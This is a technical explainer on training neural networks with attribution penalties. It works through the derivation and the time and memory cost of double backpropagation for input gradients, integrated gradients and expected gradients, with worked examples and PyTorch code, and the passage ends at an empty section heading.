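# Differentiating through attributions during training and the cost of double backpropagation

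## What is an attribution penalty, and why does training with one need a derivative of a derivative?

An attribution penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training objective. Its value depends on attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to the network's output. A feature may be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence or a laboratory value in a patient's record. The penalty is large when the attributions are large in a part of the input that ought not to matter, and training adjusts the network to shrink them. Some researchers call the term an attribution prior and the wider practice explanation-guided learning.

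Most attributions are derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Training uses derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, so a penalty on attributions requires the derivative of a derivative. Researchers have developed a series of approximations to reduce this computation.

### Networks, losses and backpropagation

A neural network computes a function $f(x;\theta)$ of an input $x$. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights that multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. A classifier produces one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. Below, $f$ is a single number from the output, such as the score of one class.

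The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training data. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many steps. At each step it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

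Backpropagation is the standard way to compute those derivatives. A forward pass computes and stores the values in each layer, from input to output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the first layer. The backward pass can also continue to the input and produce a derivative for each pixel or word.

A network applies an activation function between layers, because otherwise the layers would reduce to one linear map. The common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0,h)$, which outputs $h$ when $h$ is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 0 for negative $h$ and 1 for positive $h$, with a kink at zero.

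### Four attributions

In a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the output. In a deep network the derivative of the output with respect to a feature can stand in for the coefficient $w_i$. This gives the two simplest attributions, the input gradient and gradient times input:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x;\theta)}{\partial x_i},\qquad x_i\,g_i(x).$$

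Both are local, meaning they depend on how fast the output would change if the feature moved slightly from its present value, and that can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one variable and one ReLU, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat after $x=1$. The input gradient and gradient times input are therefore both zero at $x=2$, although $x$ is the only thing that could have changed the output.

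Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the input gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ (a black image, for instance) to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x');\theta)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is one half, the difference is 2, and the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds in general, and the property is called completeness:

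$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=f(x;\theta)-f(x';\theta).$$

Completeness determines only the sum of the attributions. A single feature can still receive an attribution near zero because positive and negative gradients cancelled along the line, and this weakness matters once training pushes attributions towards zero.

Integrated gradients also depend on the reference. Against a black reference, a black pixel always receives zero, because $x_i-x_i'$ is zero, even if its blackness decided the classification. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which replace the single reference with references drawn from the training data $D$:

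$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x');\theta)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a random position on the line, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Completeness takes a modified form, in which the attributions sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the references. If half the references in the one-ReLU example are at 0 and half are at 2, the attribution at $x=2$ is one half, because the average reference output is one half. In practice, a program estimates the expectation from $k$ random draws of $x'$ and $\alpha$, and $k$ may be very small during training.

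### The penalised objective

Erion and colleagues wrote the general training problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(\theta;X,y)+\lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta,X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary task loss on inputs $X$ with labels $y$, $\Phi$ is the table of attributions for every feature of every example, $\Omega$ is any differentiable function that turns this table into one number, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

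A classifier that should ignore the background of its images makes a plain case. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built a benchmark by placing pictures of clothing on small photographs. In one version the category of photograph correlates with the category of clothing during training, so a network can earn a low loss by recognising the photograph. The builders of the data know which pixels belong to the clothing. Let $M_i$ be 1 for a background pixel and 0 for a clothing pixel. A squared penalty on the input gradient outside the clothing is then, for one image,

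$$\Omega=\sum_i M_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 .$$

This term adds a preference among networks that fit the labels about equally well, without changing which labels are correct.

Gradient descent needs the derivative of $\Omega$ with respect to each parameter $\theta_j$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial\theta_j}=2\sum_i M_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial x_i}.$$

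The last factor is the mixed second derivative, which measures how the network's sensitivity to pixel $i$ changes when parameter $j$ changes. Ordinary training does not compute it.

A small example has one input and two weights, $f=v\cdot\max(0,wx)$, with $wx$ positive so that the ReLU is on. The input gradient is $vw$ and the penalty is $(vw)^2$. Differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights gives the mixed derivatives, which are $v$ for $w$ and $w$ for $v$. With $v=2$ and $w=3$, the input gradient is 6 and the penalty is 36. The penalty's derivatives are $2\cdot6\cdot2=24$ for $w$ and $2\cdot6\cdot3=36$ for $v$. One gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the penalty alone moves $w$ to 2.76 and $v$ to 1.64, which reduces the input gradient to about 4.5.

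The other three attributions lead to the same place. In gradient times input, the factor $x_i$ does not depend on the parameters, so it only rescales the mixed derivative. For integrated gradients the differentiation passes inside the integral:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial\theta_j}=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2 f(x'+\alpha(x-x');\theta)}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

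and expected gradients average the same expression over references. What changes from one attribution to another is where the program evaluates the mixed derivative, and how many times.

In practice, double backpropagation uses a second backward pass to compute the weighted sum that the formula requires, without forming the full table of mixed derivatives. A classifier of 28-by-28-pixel digits with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units has about 41,000 parameters and 784 inputs, so the table for one output on one image would hold about 32 million entries.

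### From double backpropagation to attribution priors

The computation is older than the idea of explaining networks with it. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, used the name double backpropagation for a training method that minimised the change in the output under small changes in the input, and they developed it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). In the notation of Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, the objective for one example is

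$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\|_2^2,$$

with $\ell$ the loss and $\nabla_x\ell$ its gradient with respect to the input. The purpose was better generalisation from training to test data, which Drucker and Le Cun reported for several architectures. Every pixel counted equally, and nobody had marked any of them as irrelevant.

Around the same time, Simard, Victorri and colleagues introduced Tangent Prop, which trains a network to match known directional derivatives. For example, a handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a slight rotation, so the output should have zero derivative along the direction in pixel space that corresponds to rotation. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, later treated both methods as special cases of one algorithm for training on a network's input derivatives. They also explained that weight decay,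 the usual penalty on the size of the weights, is no substitute. Although small weights and small derivatives are the same thing in a linear model, large weights do not always produce large derivatives in a nonlinear one.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used a gradient penalty to control a model's explanations rather than its smoothness. A mask $A$ marked the irrelevant features of each example, and the penalty applied to the input gradient only there. They shrank gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarging them on relevant ones because even relevant features should have small gradients when an input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients ought to be.

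One of their tests, Decoy MNIST, put a 4-by-4 grey swatch in a random corner of each handwritten digit image. The digit determined the swatch's shade in the training set, but the shade was random in the test set. Their network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits. On the decoy data, it reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test set. When the penalty's mask included the swatch pixels, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained on ordinary digits. This was close to an ideal case for an attribution penalty, because the shortcut occupied a small, known set of pixels.

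The quantity inside the penalty deserves a close look. Ross and colleagues differentiated the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes:

$$\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ runs over examples, $d$ over features and $k$ over classes, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. When Erion and colleagues restated this penalty two years later, they wrote it with the gradient of the loss instead. The two expressions can differ a great deal. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $m$ the difference between the two class scores. The derivative in Ross's formula is $(1-2p)\,\partial m/\partial x$, while the gradient of the cross-entropy is $-(1-p)\,\partial m/\partial x$. For an image that the network classifies correctly with $p=0.99$, the multipliers have sizes 0.98 and 0.01.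 At $p=0.5$ they are 0 and 0.5. A penalty on the loss gradient hardly touches the examples that the network already gets right with confidence, and by the end of training those are usually most of them, whereas Ross's version bears on them almost fully and leaves undecided examples alone. Both go by the name of an input-gradient penalty.

Erion and colleagues argued that input gradients were the wrong thing to penalise, because a feature can have a gradient of zero and still matter, as in the one-ReLU example. They used expected gradients instead, and extended $\Omega$ beyond masks to encourage neighbouring pixels or interacting genes to have similar attributions, or a few features to account for most of the total attribution. None of these penalties requires a target value for any single feature.

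Researchers have since used attribution penalties in several forms. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes the standard loss for images as a distance between an attribution map and a mask. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a text classifier so that its integrated-gradients scores for the words of a sentence match a given set of scores. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty inside the network. It splits the network at a chosen layer, with activations $z$, and finds a direction $v$ in activation space that corresponds to an unwanted concept. The gradient attribution is then $\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$, the derivative along $v$ of $s$, the part of the network after that layer. Gradient times input multiplies this by $\langle z,v\rangle$, which, unlike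 a pixel value, depends on the parameters of the earlier layers. Training can therefore also lower the penalty by changing the activations.

Fel and colleagues tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Training with their penalties, some built on gradients and some on direct changes to the activations, gave between 93% and 97.7%. But in a benchmark by Dembinsky and colleagues, penalties on input gradients raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, though they raised the share of attribution that fell on the object by up to 14 points on average.

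One possible reason is that the penalty did not constrain the attribution its designers intended. The loss-gradient example shows that this can happen even without approximation. Common approximations include replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation, estimating an integral from a single random sample, and using a formula that drops the second backward pass. Each makes the derivative easier to compute or reduces the computation needed, but may also change what training pushes towards zero. This raises the question of which attributions the penalty constrains with these approximations.

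## How does double backpropagation compute that derivative?

Double backpropagation treats the input gradient as another output of the program. The backward pass that computes this gradient is a chain of multiplications and additions that involve the network's weights. A program that records this chain can differentiate it the same way it differentiates the network.

A penalty on the attribution along a single direction is the easiest to follow. Let $s(x)$ be the score being attributed and let $v$ be a vector the same size as the input. For a penalty on one feature, $v$ has a 1 in that feature's position and 0 elsewhere. The attribution along $v$ is $\varphi=\langle\nabla_x s,v\rangle$ and the penalty is $\tfrac12\varphi^2$, where the one half cancels the 2 from differentiating the square.

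### The computation in five steps

1. The forward pass computes $s(x)$ and stores the intermediate values of every layer.
2. The first backward pass starts from $s$ and applies the chain rule down to the input, which gives the input gradient $g=\nabla_x s$. Along the way it multiplies by the weights and by the slopes of the activation functions. In ordinary training the program keeps only the resulting numbers. Here it also records the operations of this pass as a graph, meaning a list of which numbers produced which others.
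3. The program contracts the input gradient with the direction, $\varphi=\langle g,v\rangle$, so that a single number remains.
4. It computes $\tfrac12\varphi^2$, multiplies it by the penalty strength $\lambda$ and adds the result to the task loss.
5. The second backward pass starts from this total and runs through the recorded graph, and from there through the original forward pass, to every parameter.

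A penalty on many features at once needs no extra passes. In the masked penalty $\Omega$ on background pixels, each pixel's mixed derivative has the weight $c_i=2M_ig_i$. If the program holds these weights constant, then

$$\nabla_\theta\Omega=\nabla_\theta\sum_i c_i\,g_i ,$$

so the $c_i$ play the part of the direction $v$. One second backward pass therefore covers every masked pixel. A program that differentiated each pixel's gradient separately would need up to 784 passes for one 28-by-28 image.

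### Why no Hessian appears

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a function with respect to every pair of its variables. For a network with $n$ parameters, it has $n^2$ entries, or about 1.7 billion for the digit classifier with 41,000 parameters. The product of the Hessian and a single vector takes much less computation than the full matrix.

Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, worked out how to compute such a product directly. The starting point is that the Hessian $H$ of an error $E$ describes how the gradient changes when the weights move a small distance $r$ in a direction $d$:

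$$H d\approx\frac{\nabla E(\theta+r d)-\nabla E(\theta)}{r}.$$

This approximation needs only two gradient evaluations, but it is prone to rounding error. The step $r$ must be small for the formula to hold, which means adding tiny numbers to large weights and then subtracting two nearly identical gradients. Pearlmutter took the limit as $r$ goes to zero and differentiated each backpropagation equation with respect to $r$. This gives a second set of equations that computes $Hd$ exactly, in time and memory proportional to $n$, with about as much computation as one more gradient.

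Paul Werbos had found the same algorithm in 1988 by another route. As Pearlmutter explains, Werbos wrote the Hessian-vector product as $\nabla_\theta\langle d,\nabla_\theta E\rangle$, the gradient of a dot product, and computed both gradients by backpropagation. Reverse-mode computation of an attribution penalty likewise reduces the inner gradient to a scalar before differentiating again.

The Hessian of the error contains only derivatives with respect to the weights, while an attribution penalty needs mixed ones. The same argument still applies to one long vector that holds both the input and the parameters:

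$$\begin{pmatrix}\partial^2_{xx}s&\partial^2_{x\theta}s\\ \partial^2_{\theta x}s&\partial^2_{\theta\theta}s\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}v\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\partial^2_{xx}s\;v\\ \partial^2_{\theta x}s\;v\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower half of the result is $\nabla_\theta\varphi$, which training needs. The upper half describes how the input gradient changes with the input. The two halves are easy to confuse in a ReLU network. Zennit's *Computing Second Order Gradients*, a guide to a PyTorch library for attributions, gives an example in which the upper half is all zeros because a ReLU network is linear around almost every input, though the lower half is generally not zero.

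### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer is small enough to differentiate by hand. Let

$$s(x)=w\cdot\sigma(Wx+b)=\sum_j w_j\,\sigma(h_j),\qquad h_j=W_j\cdot x+b_j,$$

where $W_j$ is the row of weights into hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias (a constant added to its input), $w_j$ is its weight to the output and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The slope $\sigma'(h_j)$ is the unit's gate, since it scales how much of a small change in $h_j$ gets through. The first backward pass gives $\nabla_x s=\sum_j w_j\sigma'(h_j)W_j$, and contraction with $v$ gives

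$$\varphi=\sum_j w_j\,\sigma'(h_j)\,(W_j\cdot v).$$

Each unit's share of the attribution is the product of its output weight, its gate and its input weight along the direction $v$.

The row $W_j$ occurs twice in this expression, once in $W_j\cdot v$ and once inside $h_j$. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial W_j}=\underbrace{w_j\,\sigma'(h_j)\,v}_{\text{path term}}+\underbrace{w_j\,\sigma''(h_j)\,(W_j\cdot v)\,x}_{\text{gating term}}.$$

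The other parameters are simpler:

$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial w_j}=\sigma'(h_j)\,(W_j\cdot v),\qquad \frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial b_j}=w_j\,\sigma''(h_j)\,(W_j\cdot v).$$

The derivative of the penalty $\tfrac12\varphi^2$ is each of these multiplied by $\varphi$.

The path term treats the gate as fixed and points along $v$. When $v$ selects one forbidden feature, this term changes only the weight on that feature, so the unit comes to depend on it less. The gating term points along the input $x$, so it changes the weights on every feature that is nonzero in this example. This moves $h_j$ to a point where the activation function has a different slope. The bias has only a gating term, because a bias does not affect how strongly a unit weights a feature.

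A single unit with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards $-1$ and $1$, shows how much the gating term can matter. Suppose $W_1=(1,0.5)$, $w_1=1$, $b_1=0$ and $x=(1,2)$, and the second feature is forbidden, so $v=(0,1)$. Then $h_1=2$, the gate is about 0.071 and $\varphi$ is about 0.035. The path term for the weight on feature 2 is 0.071. The second derivative of tanh at 2 is about $-0.136$, so the gating term for the same weight is $-0.136\times0.5\times2$, or $-0.136$. The sum is about $-0.066$. Gradient descent on the penalty will therefore increase the weight on the forbidden feature, because a larger $h_1$ puts the unit on a flatter part of the curve, which shrinks the input gradient. This is the correct derivative of the penalty, but someone who wanted the network to ignore feature 2 probably would not have intended this result.

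### Two ReLU units

The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Every gating term therefore vanishes and only the path terms remain. Consider a network with two hidden units and these values:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad w=(1,1),\quad b=(0,0),\quad x=(1,2),\quad v=(0,1).$$

Feature 2 is again the forbidden one. The forward pass gives $h_1=1+1=2$ and $h_2=1-2=-1$, so the first unit is on, the second is off, and $s=2$. The first backward pass adds up the rows of the units that are on, which gives $\nabla_x s=(1,0.5)$. Its dot product with $v$ is $\varphi=0.5$, so the penalty is $0.125$. The second backward pass produces the derivatives in the last three rows of the table.

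| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the unit, $h_j$ | 2 | −1 |
| Gate, $\sigma'(h_j)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on feature 2, $W_j\cdot v$ | 0.5 | −1 |
| Share of $\varphi$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty's derivative for $W_j$ | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Penalty's derivative for $w_j$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty's derivative for $b_j$ | 0 | 0 |

We can check one of these numbers by changing a weight slightly. If the weight from feature 2 to unit 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.51, $\varphi$ rises to 0.51 and the penalty rises from 0.125 to about 0.130, so the penalty rises about 0.5 times as much as the weight. One gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the penalty alone lowers that weight from 0.5 to 0.45 and $w_1$ to 0.975, which reduces $\varphi$ to about 0.44.

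Unit 2 receives no gradient, although its weight on feature 2 is $-1$, twice the size of unit 1's. Its gate is closed for this input, so it contributes nothing to the input gradient, and a small change to its weights would leave the gate closed. If feature 2 fell below 1, the unit would switch on and the score would depend on feature 2 through that weight, but the penalty at $x=(1,2)$ does not account for this.

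### The same computation in PyTorch

PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, can carry out the five steps in a few lines. This program reproduces the example:

```python
import torch

W = torch.tensor([[1.0, 0.5], [1.0, -1.0]], requires_grad=True)
w = torch.tensor([1.0, 1.0], requires_grad=True)
b = torch.zeros(2, requires_grad=True)
x = torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0], requires_grad=True)
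v = torch.tensor([0.0, 1.0])

s = w @ torch.relu(W @ x + b)                      # 2.0
g, = torch.autograd.grad(s, x, create_graph=True)  # (1.0, 0.5)
phi = g @ v                                        # 0.5
penalty = 0.5 * phi ** 2                           # 0.125
penalty.backward()

print(W.grad)   # rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0)
print(w.grad)   # (0.25, 0)
```

The call to `torch.autograd.grad` is the first backward pass and `penalty.backward()` is the second. In training, the second pass would start from the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, so that one call differentiates both.

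According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad*, setting `create_graph=True` makes the library build a graph of the derivative, and the option is off by default. Without it, training can report the attribution but not change it, because `g` is a plain list of numbers with no record of how they were computed.

Leaving `create_graph` off can cause a mistake that is hard to notice. A separate option, `retain_graph`, controls whether the library keeps the graph of the forward pass after the first backward pass, and it defaults to the value of `create_graph`. If a programmer turns on `retain_graph` but leaves `create_graph` off, the training loop can run without an error, but the penalty acts as a constant in the loss and has no effect on the parameter updates. A programmer can check for this by running the second backward pass on the penalty alone and confirming that some weights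 receive a gradient.

For a batch of examples, one usually differentiates the sum of their scores. If each score depends only on its own input, each row of the resulting gradient is the input gradient of one example. This fails if a layer mixes the examples, as batch normalisation does in training when it rescales activations by the average and spread of the whole batch. The same function also accepts a weight for each output through its `grad_outputs` argument. For a classifier, a weight of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest selects that class's score. These weights apply to the outputs, while $v$ applies afterwards to the input gradient.

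Every operation in the network also needs a backward pass that the library can differentiate. Standard layers generally have one, but a programmer who writes a custom operation with its own backward rule has to check that the rule is differentiable. According to PyTorch's tutorial on the subject, an operation that supports one backward pass does not necessarily support two.

### Deeper networks

With many layers the second backward pass has a structure that is not obvious from the code. Suppose layer $k$ computes $h_k=W_kz_{k-1}+b_k$ and $z_k=\sigma(h_k)$, with $z_0=x$, and the score is $s=w\cdot z_L$. All of these quantities are now vectors with one entry per unit, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The first backward pass starts from $e_L=w$ and computes

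$$\delta_k=\sigma'(h_k)\odot e_k,\qquad e_{k-1}=W_k^\top\delta_k,$$

from the last layer to the first. It ends with the input gradient, $e_0=\nabla_x s$.

Etmann describes the whole procedure as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, in which the original forward pass makes up the first half and the original backward pass the second. Backpropagation goes through the extended network in reverse order, so the second backward pass begins by retracing the first one. Since the first backward pass ran from output to input, this part runs from input to output:

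$$u_0=v,\qquad a_k=W_ku_{k-1},\qquad u_k=\sigma'(h_k)\odot a_k .$$

This computation looks like a forward pass in which the direction $v$ replaces the input, the biases are absent, and each activation function becomes a multiplication by the gate. It ends with the attribution, $\varphi=w\cdot u_L$, so a program can also obtain $\varphi$ by forward-mode differentiation.

The remaining part goes back through the original forward pass, from the last layer to the first, and collects the effect of the parameters on the gates. It starts with $\gamma_L=0$ and computes

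$$\eta_k=\sigma''(h_k)\odot a_k\odot e_k+\sigma'(h_k)\odot\gamma_k,\qquad \gamma_{k-1}=W_k^\top\eta_k .$$

The derivatives for layer $k$ are then

$$\nabla_{W_k}\varphi=\delta_k\,u_{k-1}^\top+\eta_k\,z_{k-1}^\top,\qquad \nabla_{b_k}\varphi=\eta_k .$$

The first product is the path term and the second is the gating term. With a single layer, they reduce to the formulas above. In a deep network, the gating term of an early layer also includes that layer's effect on later gates, because changing $W_k$ changes the activations $z_k$ and therefore every later $h$. The vector $\gamma_k$ propagates this effect backward.

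For ReLUs, $\sigma''$ is zero, so $\eta_L$ is zero, then $\gamma_{L-1}$, and so on down to the first layer. The part of the computation that deals with gates produces nothing. Fel and colleagues give the result for this case. Write $D_k$ for the diagonal matrix with the gates of layer $k$, each 0 or 1, on its diagonal. Then

$$\nabla_{W_k}\,\tfrac12\varphi^2=\varphi\;D_ke_k\,u_{k-1}^\top .$$

The gradient of the score itself, which ordinary backpropagation computes, is

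$$\nabla_{W_k}s=D_ke_k\,z_{k-1}^\top .$$

The penalty's version uses the same backward signal $D_ke_k$ as ordinary backpropagation of the score, but it replaces the activation $z_{k-1}$ with the carried direction $u_{k-1}$ and scales the update by the current attribution. In the two-unit example, $D_1e_1=(1,0)$ and $u_0=v=(0,1)$, so the formula gives $(0,0.5)$ for the first row and zeros for the second, as in the table. Ordinary backpropagation would give $(1,2)$ for the first row, which is the input.

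The same formula applies to a penalty on a concept direction inside the network if $z_0$ denotes the activations at the chosen layer and $W_1$ the first weight matrix after it.

The gating part vanishes only when the penalty uses the gradient of a raw score. Penalties on the gradient of the loss or of a log-probability, such as those of Drucker and Le Cun and of Ross and colleagues, also involve the softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, which is curved even when every hidden unit is a ReLU. Etmann's derivation shows that $\eta_L$ is then generally not zero, so the biases receive a gradient and the last part of the computation is needed. Two programs that penalise an input gradient in the same ReLU network can therefore update different parameters and need different amounts of computation.

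## How much time and memory does double backpropagation cost?

An attribution penalty multiplies the computation of a training step by a factor that does not depend on the network's parameter count. The factor is about two for a penalty on the input gradient. It is much larger for integrated gradients, because every point on the line from the reference to the input needs its own double backpropagation. Memory use also grows, and it often determines whether a method will run on a given GPU.

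### A bound from theory

If a program computes one number from many inputs, a backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input using at most a small constant times the arithmetic of the original program. The constant is usually given as four or five. Andreas Griewank and Andrea Walther describe this as the cheap gradient principle in their textbook *Evaluating Derivatives*.

The principle applies a second time to an attribution penalty, because the penalty is also a single number computed by a program. With a constant of five, computing the penalty's derivative takes at most 25 times the arithmetic of a forward pass. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, so both hold for the digit classifier with 41,000 parameters and for a network with a billion.

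Real networks stay far below this limit because most of their arithmetic is multiplication by weights, and the backward pass through such a multiplication is another multiplication of the same size.

### Counting the operations

Etmann counts each multiplication by a layer's weights or their transpose as one linear operation. In a network with $L$ layers, the forward pass needs $L$ operations. The ordinary backward pass needs $L-1$, because it can stop before it reaches the input. An ordinary training step therefore takes $2L-1$ operations.

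With a penalty on the input gradient, the first backward pass has to continue to the input, so it takes $L$ operations. The second backward pass takes another $L$ to go through the recorded first backward pass, then $L-1$ to go through the original forward pass. Including the forward pass itself, the total is $4L-1$, about twice an ordinary step.

This total applies when the penalty uses the gradient of the task loss, as in Drucker and Le Cun's method. For the gradient of anything else, such as a class score, Etmann adds $L-1$ operations for the ordinary derivative of the task loss, for a total of $5L-2$. If a ReLU network's penalty uses the gradient of a raw score, the operations for the gates are unnecessary and the total is again $4L-1$.

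Calling backward once on the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty avoids the additional $L-1$ operations and brings the total back to $4L-1$, because the combined signal goes down through the layers only once.

Integrated gradients with $m$ points need more operations, because each point is a different input with its own forward pass. Each point adds at most $4L-1$ operations, or about two ordinary steps. The same is true of each of the $k$ samples in expected gradients. The table gives the totals for a 16-layer network.

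| Training step | Linear operations | With 16 layers | Multiple of an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $2L-1$ | 31 | 1 |
| Input gradient, one backward call | $4L-1$ | 63 | 2.0 |
| Input gradient of a score, separate calls | $5L-2$ | 78 | 2.5 |
| Expected gradients, $k=1$ | $6L-2$ | 94 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | $2L-1+10(4L-1)$ | 661 | 21 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | $2L-1+50(4L-1)$ | 3,181 | 103 |

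These totals exclude the arithmetic for computing each weight's derivative from the stored values. For a convolution, this takes about as much arithmetic as the convolution itself. Including it raises the ordinary step from 31 to 47 operations and the input-gradient step from 63 to 95, so the ratio is still about two.

Erion and colleagues note that the usual recommendation for integrated gradients is 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per attribution. By the count above, a training step would take about 40 to 600 times as long as an ordinary one. They describe expected gradients with $k=1$ as one additional gradient call per training step. That call also needs its own forward pass, because the sampled point lies between the image and the reference. The second backward pass has to go through both the call and its forward pass, so the table gives a multiple of three instead of two.

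Erion and colleagues' program saves some data-loading time by taking references from the batch it has already read, shifted by one position so that each image uses its neighbour as a reference. On synthetic data, they needed 100 to 200 samples before the attributions settled, but they trained their image models with $k=1$ and relied on averaging over many training steps.

Applying the penalty only at the end of training can also reduce computation. In their experiment on predicting how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, they trained the network for 120 epochs (passes through the training data) without the penalty, then for five more that alternated between the task loss and the penalty, with $k=10$. Those five epochs should take about as much computation as 100 ordinary ones, so the whole run takes less than twice as much as training without a penalty. Using the penalty in all 120 epochs would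 have taken about 20 times as much. The drawback is that the penalty acts on a network that has already learned which features to use.

### Why memory grows

Ordinary training already needs much more memory than prediction. The derivative for a weight matrix $W_k$ depends on the activations $z_{k-1}$ that entered the layer, so the program keeps each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. It can overwrite each backward signal $\delta_k$ after using it to compute the weight derivative and the signal for the layer below.

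With an attribution penalty, the program also has to store the backward signals $\delta_k$. The second backward pass uses them in the path terms $\delta_k u_{k-1}^\top$, in the reverse of the order in which the first pass produced them, so all of them must be in memory when the first pass ends. Each $\delta_k$ is as large as the layer's output, which roughly doubles the stored values. A smooth activation function needs at least one more set for the gating terms, which the program computes on the way up through the layers and uses on the way down.

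For example, the 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG-16 produce about 13.5 million activations for one image of 224 by 224 pixels, which take up 54 MB as 32-bit numbers. The signals of the first backward pass take up another 54 MB. For a batch of 16 images, storing these signals as well as the activations raises the total from about 0.9 GB to 1.7 GB.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Interpretations are Useful* that even the simplest gradient-based penalty more than doubles the memory needed for a given batch and network. That matches the growth in activation memory, but the weights, their gradients and the optimiser state do not grow, so total memory rises by a smaller factor when the network is large and the batch is small.

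Integrated gradients multiply the memory as well as the time if the program evaluates all points at once. With 50 points, one image in VGG-16 needs about 5.5 GB. The program can avoid this without any approximation, by the same device that let one backward pass cover many pixels. It first computes the attributions without recording anything and works out the weights $c_i=\partial\Omega/\partial\mathrm{IG}_i$. It then holds these weights constant and handles one point $x^{(p)}$ at a time:

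$$\nabla_\theta\Omega=\frac1m\sum_{p=1}^m\nabla_\theta\sum_i c_i\,(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f(x^{(p)};\theta)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The program then stores only the values for a single point, but it has to compute each point's forward pass and input gradient twice. This raises the operations per point from 63 to 95 in the 16-layer example.

### Penalties on every class

Some penalties sum the squared input gradients of all $C$ outputs of a classifier. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. All classes share one forward pass, but each requires its own first and second backward passes. Handling the classes one after another takes $L+C(3L-1)$ operations, or 486 for ten classes and 16 layers.

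Etmann reduces the number of operations by up to a third for ReLUs and other piecewise linear activation functions. With these functions, the last part of the second backward pass, which goes back through the original forward pass, is linear in its starting signal. The program can therefore add up the starting signals of all classes and do this part once. The total becomes $2L-1+2CL$, or 351 operations in the example, which is 28% fewer. Memory use stays close to that of one class because the program erases each class's signals as soon as it has used them.

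Etmann counted these operations but did not time them, and the saving is relative to a loop over the classes. One backward call on the whole sum would also go through the forward pass only once, but it would have to keep $C$ recorded backward passes in memory. A raw-score penalty in a ReLU network gets no saving because that part of the computation is already zero.

The saving also does not make the penalty practical for a classifier with many classes. With 1,000 classes and 16 layers, the improved version still needs about 32,000 operations, as many as roughly 1,000 ordinary steps. Penalising $\|J^\top v\|^2$ instead, where $J$ is the Jacobian and $v$ is a random unit vector with one entry per class, takes only one double backpropagation. Averaged over random draws of $v$, this equals the full penalty divided by the number of classes $C$, but each draw constrains only one combination of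 the outputs.

### Measured training times

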